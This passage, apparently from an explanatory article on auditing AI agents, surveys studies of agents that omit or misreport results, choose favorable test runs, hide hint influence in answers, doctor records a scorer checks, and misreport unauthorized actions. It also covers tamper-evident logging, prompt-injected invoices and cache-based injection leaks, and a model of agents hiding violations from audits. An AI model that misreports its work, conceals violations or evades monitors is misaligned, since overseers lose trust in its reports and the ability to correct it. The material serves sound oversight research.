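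FaithDetector can catch an omission that makes a claim too broad, such as "Done" when part of the work is missing. But it starts from the claims in the report, so it misses events unrelated to any of those claims. To find those events, a checker has to start from the record and see whether the report conveys what happened, as Xu and colleagues did.

### Research systems that pick the favorable result

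AI systems that carry out whole research projects run many experiments and then choose which one to write up. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Machine learning researchers normally develop a method on training data, choose among versions using validation data, and check the chosen version on separate test data. If they choose by the test result, that result is no longer a fair measure.

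Suppose five methods each have a true accuracy of 70%, and chance moves their test scores by a standard deviation of two percentage points. The highest of the five scores will average about 72.3%. A paper that reports only the top-scoring method would contain a correct number from a real experiment, but it would overstate how well the method works.

To test whether the systems choose this way, the researchers took five runs from each of 20 projects. Within each project, the runs ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. The researchers then reversed the test scores, so that the run with the worst training and validation results had the best test result, and had each system choose again. Each percentage below comes from 200 choices.

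| System | Chose the best run on training and validation, before → after | Chose the worst, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% → 43.5% | 1% → 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82% → 31.5% | 0% → 49% |

Only the test scores had changed, so they must have influenced the choice. The systems' design causes this by letting the component that scores the runs see the test results.

The systems also left changes to the data out of their reports. In one experiment, the researchers made 20% of the validation and test labels wrong, which should have limited accuracy to about 80%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in two runs. In those and several other runs, it had used a subset of the data or created its own data, and its papers sometimes didn't disclose this.

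### How much more an auditor finds with the logs

Luo and colleagues then tested how well an AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find such problems. It looked for one type of flaw at a time, with instructions specific to that flaw. For each of four types, it judged 200 cases, half of which had the flaw, first from the paper alone and then with the logs and code as well.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
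|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, all four flaws | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Favorable selection caught | 32% | 67% |
| False alarms for favorable selection | 25% | 27% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did little better than chance. The extra material more than doubled the share of favorable selections the auditor caught and barely increased false alarms. Two other flaws were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers inserted examples by hand and edited the logs to match. These inserted examples may have been easier to find than natural ones. A false-alarm rate above one in four would also create a lot of work for a journal.

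*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, running eight combinations of model and harness on 100 research tasks each. An AI judge with access to each run's code, logs, data and report found that the agent overclaimed while concealing negative results in 78.1% of the 800 runs and omitted critical limitations in 62.2%. In 82.5%, the agent identified a serious flaw while reviewing its own work but did not revise its conclusion. One agent, forecasting the energy demand of heating and cooling systems, diagnosed a broken baseline that a single line of code could have fixed, but left it unchanged and opened its abstract with the affected claim.

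Experts labeled the failures in 50 of these runs. The judge found 80.7% of them, while a model that read only the transcript in a single pass found 63.5%. The judge also followed a detailed set of rules and had to redo weak analyses, so the difference can't be attributed to its access to the files alone.

These comparisons are relevant to monitors that receive shortened transcripts. Xu and colleagues show that fewer questions can be answered from a shorter record, and Luo and colleagues show a direct effect on detection. But an agent composes a paper or report, whereas a company might shorten a transcript by cutting tool outputs or sampling steps. One method could preserve more of the relevant evidence than another in the same number of tokens, so anyone who shortens a monitor's input to save money would need to measure detection on both the full and shortened versions.

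### Hints that appear in the reasoning but not the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A monitor that reads this *thinking trace* might learn of an influence that the answer leaves out. For example, agents expressed some doubts about altered tool results only in their reasoning. In *Lie to Me*, Young (March 2026) tested whether thinking traces reveal such influences, using 12 open reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and again with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, and another presented it as coming from a stolen answer key.

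Young searched the thinking traces and the final answers separately for words that acknowledged the hint, such as "professor":

| Model | Acknowledged in thinking trace | Acknowledged in answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Average of all 12 | about 87.5% | about 28.6% |

Young interprets the gap as models suppressing the acknowledgment, but answer length may be a simpler explanation for part of it. The prompt told models to select exactly one answer, so a bare letter was a complete response, and some models may write shorter answers than others. Either way, an overseer who reads only GPT-OSS-120B's answers would never learn that a hint was present.

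Keyword matching is also a loose test. Young describes it as approximate, and it would count a trace that mentions the professor only to dismiss the claim. The main analysis instead used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the written reasoning depended on the hint. Across 10,276 cases in which a model had switched to the hinted answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time by this standard, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%.

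The choice of test matters most for the professor hint. The acknowledgment rate was 97.3% with a method that accepted keyword matches and used other models only when there were none, but 53.9% by Claude's assessment. The wording of the hints probably matters too. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in these tests, compared with 39% in an earlier study that Young cites, and Young suggests that more explicit hints are one reason for the difference.

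Models with longer reasoning traces were no more likely to acknowledge a hint. GPT-OSS-120B had the second-shortest traces, with a median of 951 tokens, and the second-highest acknowledgment rate as judged by Claude (84.9%). OLMo-3-7B-Think had the longest, at 3,818 tokens, and a rate of 56.9%.

### Completeness as information flow

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, define complete reasoning without reference to particular words. If P is the prompt, C is the written reasoning and A is the answer, the reasoning is *complete* when

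I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

The left side measures how much the prompt still helps to predict the answer for someone who has already read the reasoning. It can also be written as

I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C)

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer. Suppose the reasoning leaves answers B and D equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty, and a hint in the prompt settles which one the model picks. Reading the prompt removes the whole bit, so one bit of information reached the answer without passing through the reasoning. If the reasoning had included "the professor says D, so I choose D", nothing would be left for the prompt to add.

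However, a model can meet this condition without naming the hint. If the hint leads it to invent a plausible argument for D, and it then answers D, the reasoning already determines the answer and the formula gives zero. The definition detects only influence that bypasses the written reasoning, so it misses influence that shaped the reasoning without showing in its wording, which is often what an overseer wants to know about.

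Jia and colleagues add two conditions. Reasoning is *sufficient* if a reader could work out the answer from it, and *necessary* if changing it would change the answer. They tested ways of estimating all three conditions on two models, using cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. According to four AI judges, one model acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and the other in 54.3%. Measures based on uncertainty and on the model's internal gradients ranked the two models correctly, but one measure of necessity reversed the order.

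### Does faithful reasoning have to name every influence?

A common reply to the hint studies is that reasoning can be faithful without naming everything that affected it. A written trace is only a small part of the computation behind an answer. A hint might determine which approach a model tries first, while the steps that follow actually produce the answer. Such reasoning could be necessary and sufficient in the sense above without mentioning the hint. Young cites a 2025 argument by Baker and colleagues that unfaithful reasoning can still be very useful to a monitor. The text need only correlate with safety-relevant behavior, not reflect the model's computation perfectly.

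The reply is right that failing to acknowledge a hint does not prove the rest of the reasoning is invented, and that a monitor may still catch a dangerous plan in an incomplete trace. It is less convincing for an overseer who wants to know what evidence decided an outcome. In the cases Young counted, the model gave one answer without the hint and the hinted answer with it, so a reader who doesn't know about the hint has missed the evidence that decided the answer, even if every written step is real.

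A workable standard would require an agent to name an influence in its reasoning only if removing that influence would change the decision. The supplier agent would not have to mention every document that affected its choice of words, but it should mention an "already approved" stamp on an invoice if it would have refused payment without the stamp. An overseer can test this by replaying the decision with the stamp removed, without relying on the agent's account.

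### What omissions show about intent

These studies show that agents leave out relevant information, but not that they do so to mislead anyone. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* states that its data do not show intent, and suggests that a tendency toward coherent stories, acquired in training, could explain why reports drift toward the plan. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that their systems deliberately reported only flattering metrics. In the module-shadowing trials, the agents' comments show that they had noticed a risk, but not why they left it out of the report.

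One innocent explanation for a false or incomplete report is that the agent lacked information. Researchers can test this by giving the agent an accurate log before it reports. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) did so in *The Agent Knew*, using simulated tasks in which agents had taken an unauthorized action and then asked for permission as if they had not yet acted. The log reduced the share of false reports only from 80% to 71%. The agents already had the relevant facts in their context, so forgetting can explain few of these reports. Ordinary omissions may be easier to correct, since coding reports became more informative when rewritten with the full record at hand.

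## Logging what was discarded

An overseer can't rely on an agent to record what it discarded, because the agent may misreport what it read, and could edit the record if it has access to it. *Give your agent a job it cannot finish* (Neely, 2026) reports that OpenAI said on December 3 that its audits had found models fabricating replacement records without telling the user. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI tried to doctor records they expected a scorer to check. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

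This is why Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write the record, in a separate store that the agent can't modify. When a harness undoes a failed attempt, it removes those steps from the session history, so a log kept there would be lost too.

The design assumes an attacker who controls some of what the agent reads, such as an invoice or a web page, but not the harness or the store, so it does not cover a compromised harness or an operator who rewrites the store. A company that audits its own agents may accept that limit, but a regulator has more reason to doubt the operator and would want some of the evidence held elsewhere.

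### Eight places to record

A harness moves material between the model's working context, the session history, the agent's long-term memory, and the outside environment of files, web pages and services. Shah and Kathrotia call each move a *state transfer* and specify what to record at eight of them. In the table, a "rule" is a *deterministic* check, meaning ordinary code that always gives the same result for the same input, and a "model" check calls a language model.

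| Transfer | What happens | Main things to record | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | A tool result enters the context | Source, trust and sensitivity labels, the tool call that produced it | Rule |
| Context assembly | Rule files, tool descriptions and memories enter the prompt | Hashes of each, decisions to admit memories | Rule |
| Compaction | A summary replaces older history | Identifiers and user constraints kept or dropped, pointer to the full transcript | Rule for identifiers, model for constraints |
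| Memory write | The agent saves something for later | Source, writer, how much authority the source had | Rule for source, model for authority |
| Consolidation | Software merges saved memories | Sources, authority, entries replaced or revoked | Rule for sources, model for authority |
| Action | A tool call changes something | Arguments, approval, how often the agent has used that approval | Mostly rule |
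| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | Matching IDs for files, transcript, memory and cache | Rule |
| Delegation | A helper agent receives part of the task | Task, permissions, returned result | Rule |

Fixed rules take little compute, and instructions in the prompt can't override them, but they fail when wording changes. "Never pay without calling first" and "phone confirmation precedes payment" impose the same constraint but share almost no words, so only a model can match them. To protect that check, the harness can extract the user's constraints before any untrusted text enters the context. After compaction, a model checks whether the summary still contains each constraint, and a fixed rule blocks or repairs the summary if any are missing. The harness also saves the checker's prompt and output, because a hostile document could cause errors in the check too.

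The observation record in this design covers only what a tool returned, not the documents a search left out. To capture those, the search tool would need its own audit point that records the full ranking and, if anyone plans to correct statistically for the selection, the probability of each choice.

### A sample compaction record

The supplier agent's compaction could produce the record below. The values are invented and the hashes (short codes computed from a text) are shortened, but the fields follow Shah and Kathrotia's common format.

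| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Transfer | Compaction, session 8841, step 31, 14:07:22 |
| Previous record | Hash 7c1e… |
| Acting component and principal | Harness, for the accounts department |
| Active approvals | None |
| Input segments | User request (19ab…, trusted); purchase order (5d40…, trusted); contract (e83f…, trusted); invoice (02c7…, untrusted) |
| Output segment | Summary (b65a…, untrusted) |
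| Identifiers kept | Supplier, invoice and order numbers |
| Identifiers dropped | "Clause 9.2", supplier's phone number |
| User constraints | "Recommend only, do not pay": kept |
| Checks | Identifier match (deterministic): two missing. Constraint check (model): passed, prompt and output saved |
| Full transcript | Archive 8841/31, hash 4f9d… |

The constraint check passed even though the summary lost the phone-call clause, because the list of constraints contains only what the user said. The only clue is in the list of dropped identifiers, which in a real record might include dozens of harmless ones. An auditor who follows that clue still has to open the transcript to learn what clause 9.2 required.

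A cautious harness gives a summary the lowest trust level of anything in it, so the invoice makes this summary untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarizing trusted and untrusted material separately so that one invoice doesn't lower the trust level of everything else. If a provider returns compaction as an encrypted item, the harness can record the item's hash but can't fill in the rows for what the compaction kept and dropped.

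### How a hash chain exposes changes

A *hash function* turns a text of any length into a short code. Changing one character of the text changes the code, and nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same code. In a *hash chain*, every record includes the hash of the one before it. With H as the hash function, three records from the supplier check would look like this:

h₁ = H("Search: opened 12 documents", 0)

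h₂ = H("Compaction: dropped clause 9.2", h₁)

h₃ = H("Report: recommends payment", h₂)

Suppose someone later changes the middle record to "dropped nothing". Its hash no longer matches the h₂ stored in the third record. The forger could recompute both hashes to make the chain consistent, but the final hash would then differ from h₃, and an auditor who holds a copy of h₃ would notice. The auditor would also notice if someone deleted the last record, even though the remaining two still form a valid chain.

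Operators can sign records so that a forger also needs a secret key, or periodically send the latest hash to an outside party. Shah and Kathrotia's Agent Flight Recorder system can publish its hashes on a public ledger. In tests on synthetic workloads, it detected edited, deleted and reordered records. It logs agents' actions but not what compaction removed.

### An unaltered log can still be incomplete

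Now suppose the harness never wrote the compaction record at all:

h₁ = H("Search: opened 12 documents", 0)

h₂ = H("Report: recommends payment", h₁)

Both links are valid, and an outside copy of the last hash would match. The log therefore has *integrity*, meaning that nobody altered it after the harness wrote it. But it lacks *completeness* because an event is missing, and a hash chain can't reveal an event that was never added to it.

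An attacker can cause such gaps without touching the store. A hostile document might get the agent to use a side channel that the harness doesn't log, such as a script that downloads more pages. The harness would record that the script ran, but perhaps not what it fetched. An attacker can also trick a model-based extractor into leaving a field blank, or flood the harness with trivial events until its log buffer overflows. Shah and Kathrotia regard unlogged side channels and flooding as unsolved.

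Overseers can find some gaps in the log by comparing it with records that others keep. The bank-checking services have their own lists of requests, and the model provider's bill shows how many calls the agent made. If the bill shows 40 calls and the log shows 38, two are missing from the log. But if the agent read a file on its own machine, there may be no outside record of it.

A complete and unaltered log can still contain false information. Suppose a fraudulent invoice includes the line "Source: finance department, verified". A harness that reads sources from the text would label the invoice as trusted and preserve that label in the log. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which one such planted line caused a simple source check to miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The fix was to label each result by the tool call that produced it and ignore any claim in the text about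 its origin.

### Tests with 240 runs

Shah and Kathrotia built the eight audit points in Python and tested them on 240 multi-step runs. Half were benign and included approved privileged actions, ordinary compactions and clean rollbacks. The other 120 contained planted faults, 20 of each of six types:

- an injected instruction with a false source
- a constraint lost in compaction
- a saved memory that had gained more authority than its source
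- reuse of an old approval after a rollback
- a rollback that left the server's cache unchanged
- a helper agent that exceeded its permissions or mishandled restricted data

They compared their records with a log containing only tool calls and with traces in the format of OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring software.

| Log | Faulty runs caught | False alarms | Faulty step identified |
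|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry trace | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, deterministic checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The OpenTelemetry traces produced false alarms because they had no lasting record of approvals, so approved privileged actions looked like violations. The deterministic checks missed only cases where a summary dropped a constraint but kept every identifier. Adding the model checks raised the number of faulty runs caught from 110 to 118.

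The researchers also removed groups of fields to see which helped most in finding the faulty step. Without the links between input and output segments, the share of steps identified fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. It fell to 65.0% without approvals and cache IDs, and to 83.3% without the before-and-after comparisons for rewrites.

These results are close to a best case because the same team designed the records and chose the faults, and each fault type corresponds to a field in the record. None of the six faults involved a document that a search failed to return or a finding that the agent left out of its report. The ordinary traces did worse mainly because they lack the necessary fields. That is a fair criticism of those formats, but it doesn't show how often such faults occur in real use.

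The deterministic part adds negligible time. Over 20,000 trials, writing and checking a record took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for seven of the transfers. Compaction took longer, at 81.6 microseconds, because the code has to compare identifiers before and after. Each model check requires an extra call, and Shah and Kathrotia did not measure the overhead of these checks or how many real failures they would catch.

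### Volume, privacy and retention

The records averaged 524 bytes, so a run with 1,000 transfers produces about half a megabyte. That is roughly the size of a log of a large model's attention selections for one generated token. A million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte, plus the full transcripts. Screenshots are much larger, and an agent using a graphical interface could generate gigabytes of them in a single run. The harness can't capture them again later because the screen will have changed.

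Saving everything an agent discarded also means saving personal data that nobody used. Shah and Kathrotia propose storing identifiers as *keyed hashes*, which nobody can compute without a secret key. With an ordinary hash, someone could recover a short account number by hashing every possible number until one matched. Text that a reviewer may need to read goes into an encrypted or access-controlled store.

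Deleting that text early protects privacy but limits later audits. An auditor can use the remaining hash to confirm that a copy found elsewhere is genuine, but not to judge whether the discarded text was relevant. If part of a conversation becomes a long-term memory, the operator also has to keep the original for as long as the memory exists. Otherwise an auditor who finds the memory years later can't trace where it came from.

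### Deleted from the record but still in use

A model may keep using something the harness has deleted, even when the log correctly records the deletion. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested this with agents that had to send a sensitive document. A policy authorized only the finance desk to receive it. While exploring an option, each agent read text that named an attacker's address instead. The application then rejected that option and removed it from the transcript, but the server kept the KV cache from before the removal.

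The researchers then ran the final step twice with the same new tokens, once with the old cache and once with a cache rebuilt from the cleaned transcript, so any difference in the recipient had to come from the cache. They tested 63 combinations of seven open models, three ways of delivering the attacker's text and three strengths of wording. The document went to the attacker in 25 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt one. The final request never contained the attacker's text, so reading the request or the transcript would not have explained the result.

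Phi-3.5-mini and GLM-4-9B each sent the document to the attacker in all nine of their cases, Granite-3.3-8B in six and Qwen2.5-14B in one. The other three models never did. Text that only stated a recipient was enough in 7 of 21 cases, compared with 10 of 21 for direct orders. Replacing the attacker's words in the old cache with neutral ones of the same length eliminated all 25 failures, which rules out the cache's length as the cause.

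The problem arises only if software keeps a session's cache after the application cancels a step. Caches that reuse only text present in the new request are safe. Zhang and Yang could not tell what commercial providers do with hidden caches. The 63 cases were also chosen conditions, so 25 of 63 isn't an estimate of how often the problem occurs in practice. Auditors can use the cache ID in Shah and Kathrotia's rollback record to check whether the server started from a fresh cache. If the provider hides this, the harness records the cache state as unknown.

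Long-term memory raises a similar problem. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) put a made-up secret code in an agent's memory, had software build a summary of the memory, and then deleted the original entry. A matched agent went through the same steps without receiving the code. When asked one direct question, Qwen2.5-7B agents that had received the code revealed it in about two-thirds of cases, while the matched agents never did.

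That result is unsurprising, because the summary copied the entries word for word and was deliberately excluded from the deletion. In a more informative test, the memory held only the separate parts of each code and a public rule for combining them, so a search for the full code would have found nothing. Three models still reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases. Some recorded failures in these tests may have been correct answers that the scoring software rejected because they were in the wrong format.

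When the software also removed or rebuilt every summary that drew on the deleted entry, nobody recovered a code. This worked because the test system had a complete list of each summary's sources. A real system would need the source links that Shah and Kathrotia record when memories are written and consolidated, so reliable deletion requires logging, as audits do. An auditor shouldn't count an item as discarded until the log also accounts for its copies and summaries.

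### More audits can mean better concealment

A good log also affects how agents behave if they expect someone to read it. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Gans and Holden (2026) model an agent that can break a rule and use resources to hide the violation, for instance by rewriting its command history or working through a part of the system with weaker logging. More frequent audits deter some violations, but agents that still break the rule have more reason to hide it, so audits may catch a smaller share of those agents.

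Suppose an agent loses 10 points if it is caught and 3 points whenever it hides a violation. Suppose also that an audit detects 90% of open violations and 20% of hidden ones.

| Runs audited | Expected cost, open | Expected cost, hidden | Agent's choice if it violates | Chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.6 | 3.8 | Open | 36% |
| 60% | 5.4 | 4.2 | Hidden | 12% |

An agent that gains 4 points from the violation commits it only at the lower audit rate. An agent that gains 5 commits it at both rates, but its chance of being caught falls from 36% at the lower rate to 12% at the higher one. An overseer who counted only detected violations would see a sharp drop and could wrongly attribute all of it to deterrence.

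In the model, harsher penalties can solve this if some evidence survives. With a penalty of 2,000 points and audits of just 1% of runs, an agent that hides a violation can expect to lose 0.01 × 0.2 × 2,000 + 3 = 7 points, which is enough to deter both agents. But if hiding destroys all the evidence, the expected loss is 3 points at any penalty and any audit rate, and both agents violate. The overseer then has to make hiding harder, as a store beyond the agent's reach is meant to do, or make violations less attractive, for example by giving credit for stopping when a task can't be done.

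Gans and Holden also require that the agent can't find out whether it will be audited. If it can find out with some effort, rare audits with severe penalties become especially vulnerable, because the agent can limit its violations to runs that won't be audited. Choosing which runs to audit after they have finished avoids this. In their analysis of the July incident at OpenAI, the evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it. They attribute the failure of oversight to an expected penalty that was too small and a scoring method that was fixed in advance, so the agents could learn about it.

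The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how any deployed agent responds to audits. It also assumes that the developer can set penalties through training, though it acknowledges that a stated penalty may not change what an agent prefers. Its point about evidence needs fewer assumptions, since an audit can't detect a violation that left no evidence.

### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act will require systems classed as high-risk to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring by the provider after sale and by the organization using the system.

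Providers must keep these logs for at least six months, according to the Act's text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organizations that use the systems. Both duties cover only logs under the organization's control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

None of this applies yet. The original date was August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 moved it to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the new date is August 2, 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the whole part of the Act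 containing these three articles.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention discarded evidence. It itemizes what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a police database. Those logs must include the time of use, the database, the people who verified the result, and the input data "for which the search has led to a match". The list doesn't require input data that produced no match, although that data would include any missed matches.

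For other high-risk systems, the general wording leaves room for argument. If a hiring system's filter drops half of an applicant's file, a regulator could say the log should record this as an event relevant to identifying a risk. The provider could reply that logging inputs, outputs and errors gives enough traceability for the system's purpose. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that such logs are insufficient where people and AI work together, but mainly because they miss failures of delegation and human oversight.

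Even a broad reading would help only if the organization holds the relevant log. A company that rents a search service may never receive the full ranking, and the six-month duty doesn't cover logs the company doesn't control. The National Law Review's list of high-risk areas also doesn't include checking supplier invoices, so the company in the supplier check may have no duty under these articles to log anything.

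## Sampling the discarded material to estimate what was missed

Even when someone has kept all the discarded material, there is usually too much to read. Lawyers in the United States have dealt with this problem for decades. In a civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and lawyers call the documents that fit a demand *responsive*. A large company may have to search millions of emails and files, so it uses software to decide which ones to set aside. Its opponents can't see what it set aside, and they have good reason to worry that some of it is responsive. In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues describe a 1985 study in which experienced lawyers believed their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the responsive documents, when the searches had found about 20%.

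A federal court first approved *technology-assisted review* (TAR) in 2012. In a common version, software scores every document, reviewers read the highest-scoring ones, and the software updates its scores based on their decisions. Reviewers stop when few responsive documents are turning up and leave the rest unread. Newer tools use a language model to classify each document according to written instructions.

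### The elusion test

To check the discarded set, the company draws a random sample from it and has qualified people judge each document. The share they find responsive is an estimate of elusion:

elusion = responsive documents in the discarded set / all documents in the discarded set

The requesting side usually cares more about *recall*, the share of responsive documents that the review found:

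recall = responsive documents found / all responsive documents in the collection

Low elusion doesn't guarantee high recall, because elusion is measured as a share of the discarded documents and recall as a share of the responsive ones. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, a collection of 1,000,000 documents contains 100,000 responsive ones. The review discards 900,000 documents, of which 5%, or 45,000, are responsive. It therefore finds only 55,000 of the 100,000 responsive documents, which is 55% recall despite 5% elusion.

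### One review, two estimates of recall

The choice of which documents to sample can matter more than the size of the sample. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from an association of specialists in electronic evidence, gives a hypothetical review of 5,000,000 documents. People marked 250,000 as responsive and 750,000 as non-responsive, and they never read the other 4,000,000. Validators then sampled all three groups:

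| Group | Documents | Sampled | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 250,000 | 500 | 450 (90%) | 225,000 |
| Marked non-responsive | 750,000 | 500 | 200 (40%) | 300,000 |
| Unreviewed | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 (2%) | 80,000 |
| Total | 5,000,000 | 3,000 | 690 | 605,000 |

A company that sampled only the unreviewed documents would estimate 80,000 misses and assume that its reviewers had made no mistakes:

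recall = 250,000 / (250,000 + 80,000) = 76%

With all three samples, the number of responsive documents found drops to 225,000, and the total includes the 300,000 that reviewers wrongly rejected:

recall = 225,000 / (225,000 + 300,000 + 80,000) = 37%

Almost all of the difference comes from the wrongly rejected documents. Correcting for those alone would lower the estimate to 40%, while correcting only for documents wrongly marked responsive would lower it to 74%. A larger sample of the unreviewed documents would not have helped. The sample of 2,000 already gives the first estimate a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 81%, but that interval doesn't account for the reviewers' mistakes.

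Real reviews show similar gaps, although a 40% error rate among rejected documents is high and the article's author, Douglas Forrest, advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests. Forrest cites a 2024 study in which sampling only the unreviewed documents overestimated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in five comparisons, at worst giving 91% instead of 55%. In a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, a TAR tool's estimated recall was 100% because a sample of its discards contained no responsive documents. An expert who judged a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing how the review had classified each document, put recall at 64%. The tool's discards did not include the missing documents because human reviewers had rejected them.

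### What a clean sample can rule out

A sample with no responsive documents still leaves room for many misses. If a share *p* of the discarded set is responsive, the chance that a random sample of *n* documents contains none of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the *Rule of Three*. For a clean sample of 2,399 documents, the upper limit on elusion is therefore 3/2,399, or about 0.125%, at 95% confidence. At that limit, a discarded set of 4,000,000 documents would contain about 5,000 missed documents.

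Whether 5,000 is a lot depends on how many the review found. If it found 250,000, recall is at least 98%. If it found 5,000, recall could be as low as 50%, even though the sample contained nothing relevant.

The number 2,399 comes from a standard formula for estimating a percentage to within two points at 95% confidence. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, call the legal industry's attachment to the number "an odd fixation". A two-point margin is of little use when elusion itself is a fraction of a point. Estimating recall to within five points takes about 385 *responsive* documents in the sample. If 1% of the collection is responsive, people have to read about 38,500 documents to find that many.

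Ahmadia and colleagues show how imprecise a smaller sample can be. In their example, a company has 500,000 documents, and an earlier sample suggested that about 10,000 of them were responsive. The company samples 1,500 discarded documents and finds 10 responsive ones. Its best estimate of recall is 67%, but the 95% interval runs from 41% to 83%. Even this range is too narrow, because it is calculated as if the estimate of 10,000 were exact.

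### Testing until a sample passes

A company that fails an elusion test often reviews more documents and tests again. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, explain why this makes the final result too optimistic. Each new sample gives the company another chance to pass by luck, and it stops testing once it passes.

Suppose the company stops its review when a random sample of 300 documents contains nothing responsive, and the true elusion is 1%. The chance of passing a single test is 4.9% (0.99³⁰⁰). If the extra review between tests finds almost nothing, so that elusion stays near 1%, the chance of passing at least one of ten tests is about 40%. The company could then report "no responsive documents in a random sample of 300", which would be accurate but misleading if it left out any earlier failed tests.

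One remedy is to set a maximum number of tests in advance and make each one stricter. With at most five tests, requiring 99% confidence in each keeps the total chance of a false pass at or below 5%. The sample size needed for a 1% limit then rises from about 300 to about 460.

Lewis and colleagues propose a different remedy. Before the review starts, people judge a random sample from the whole collection and set aside its *r* responsive documents as markers. The review stops when it has independently found *j* of them. To be 95% confident that recall is at least *t*, the company uses the smallest *j* for which

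Σ (from k = 0 to j − 1) C(r,k) × tᵏ × (1 − t)ʳ⁻ᵏ ≥ 0.95

If the target is 80% recall and there are 14 markers, the review must find all 14 before it stops, because a review with 80% recall would find them all only 4.4% of the time (0.8¹⁴). With 158 markers, the review can stop after finding 135. Because the company fixes *j* in advance, it can check the review's progress as often as it likes without weakening the guarantee. But the guarantee depends on correct judgments of the sample, and finding 158 responsive documents takes a lot of searching when they are rare.

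### How much can such samples establish?

In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, Grossman and Cormack (2021) argue that the industry expects far too much of these samples. A sample of 385 or even 2,400 documents "may identify a major failure, but cannot guarantee success". In their view, recall is meant for comparing search methods under controlled conditions, and a company can't estimate it precisely within one case. Experts also disagree about what is relevant, so an expert who judged an entire collection would score only about 65% on recall when measured against a second expert's judgments.

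Grossman and Cormack also object to testing one stage in isolation. If keyword searches keep 70% of the responsive documents, software keeps 80% of those and human reviewers keep 75% of what remains, overall recall is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42%. A company could accurately report 80% recall for its software even though the whole process found only 42% of the responsive documents. They think courts should ask whether a company used methods that had performed well in published experiments.

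Ahmadia and colleagues put more trust in sampling. They recommend drawing a single random sample from the whole collection at the end, reporting the interval with the estimate, and reading the missed documents for patterns. They point out that the law requires a reasonable search, not a perfect one, and that a clean sample shows that elusion is probably below some limit. Both sides have a commercial interest. Three of the article's five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software, and Grossman runs a consulting firm in the field.

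Both sides would accept the result of a sample large enough to expose a 40% error rate, and such a sample takes little effort to review. They disagree mainly on whether a passing score is good evidence that a particular review succeeded. The Rule of Three supports Grossman and Cormack on this point when responsive documents are rare.

### The LinkedIn ruling

According to Forrest, judges in lawsuits over Uber and insulin prices rejected proposals to sample only the unreviewed documents, and ordered samples from the same three groups as in the 5,000,000-document example. But two rulings in summer 2026 limited what the requesting side can demand.

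In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, subscribers accuse the company of monopolizing its market. LinkedIn planned to run 25 keyword searches on the files of 19 employees, then have Relativity aiR, a generative AI tool, decide which of the resulting 204,444 documents were responsive. People would check samples from each category. The plaintiffs asked the court to stop LinkedIn from using keywords first, because the AI would never review the documents the searches excluded. They also asked for LinkedIn's elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the AI's work.

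LinkedIn replied that it had already disclosed more than the parties' agreement required, and that running the AI on every file would be disproportionately expensive. Two employees' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes.

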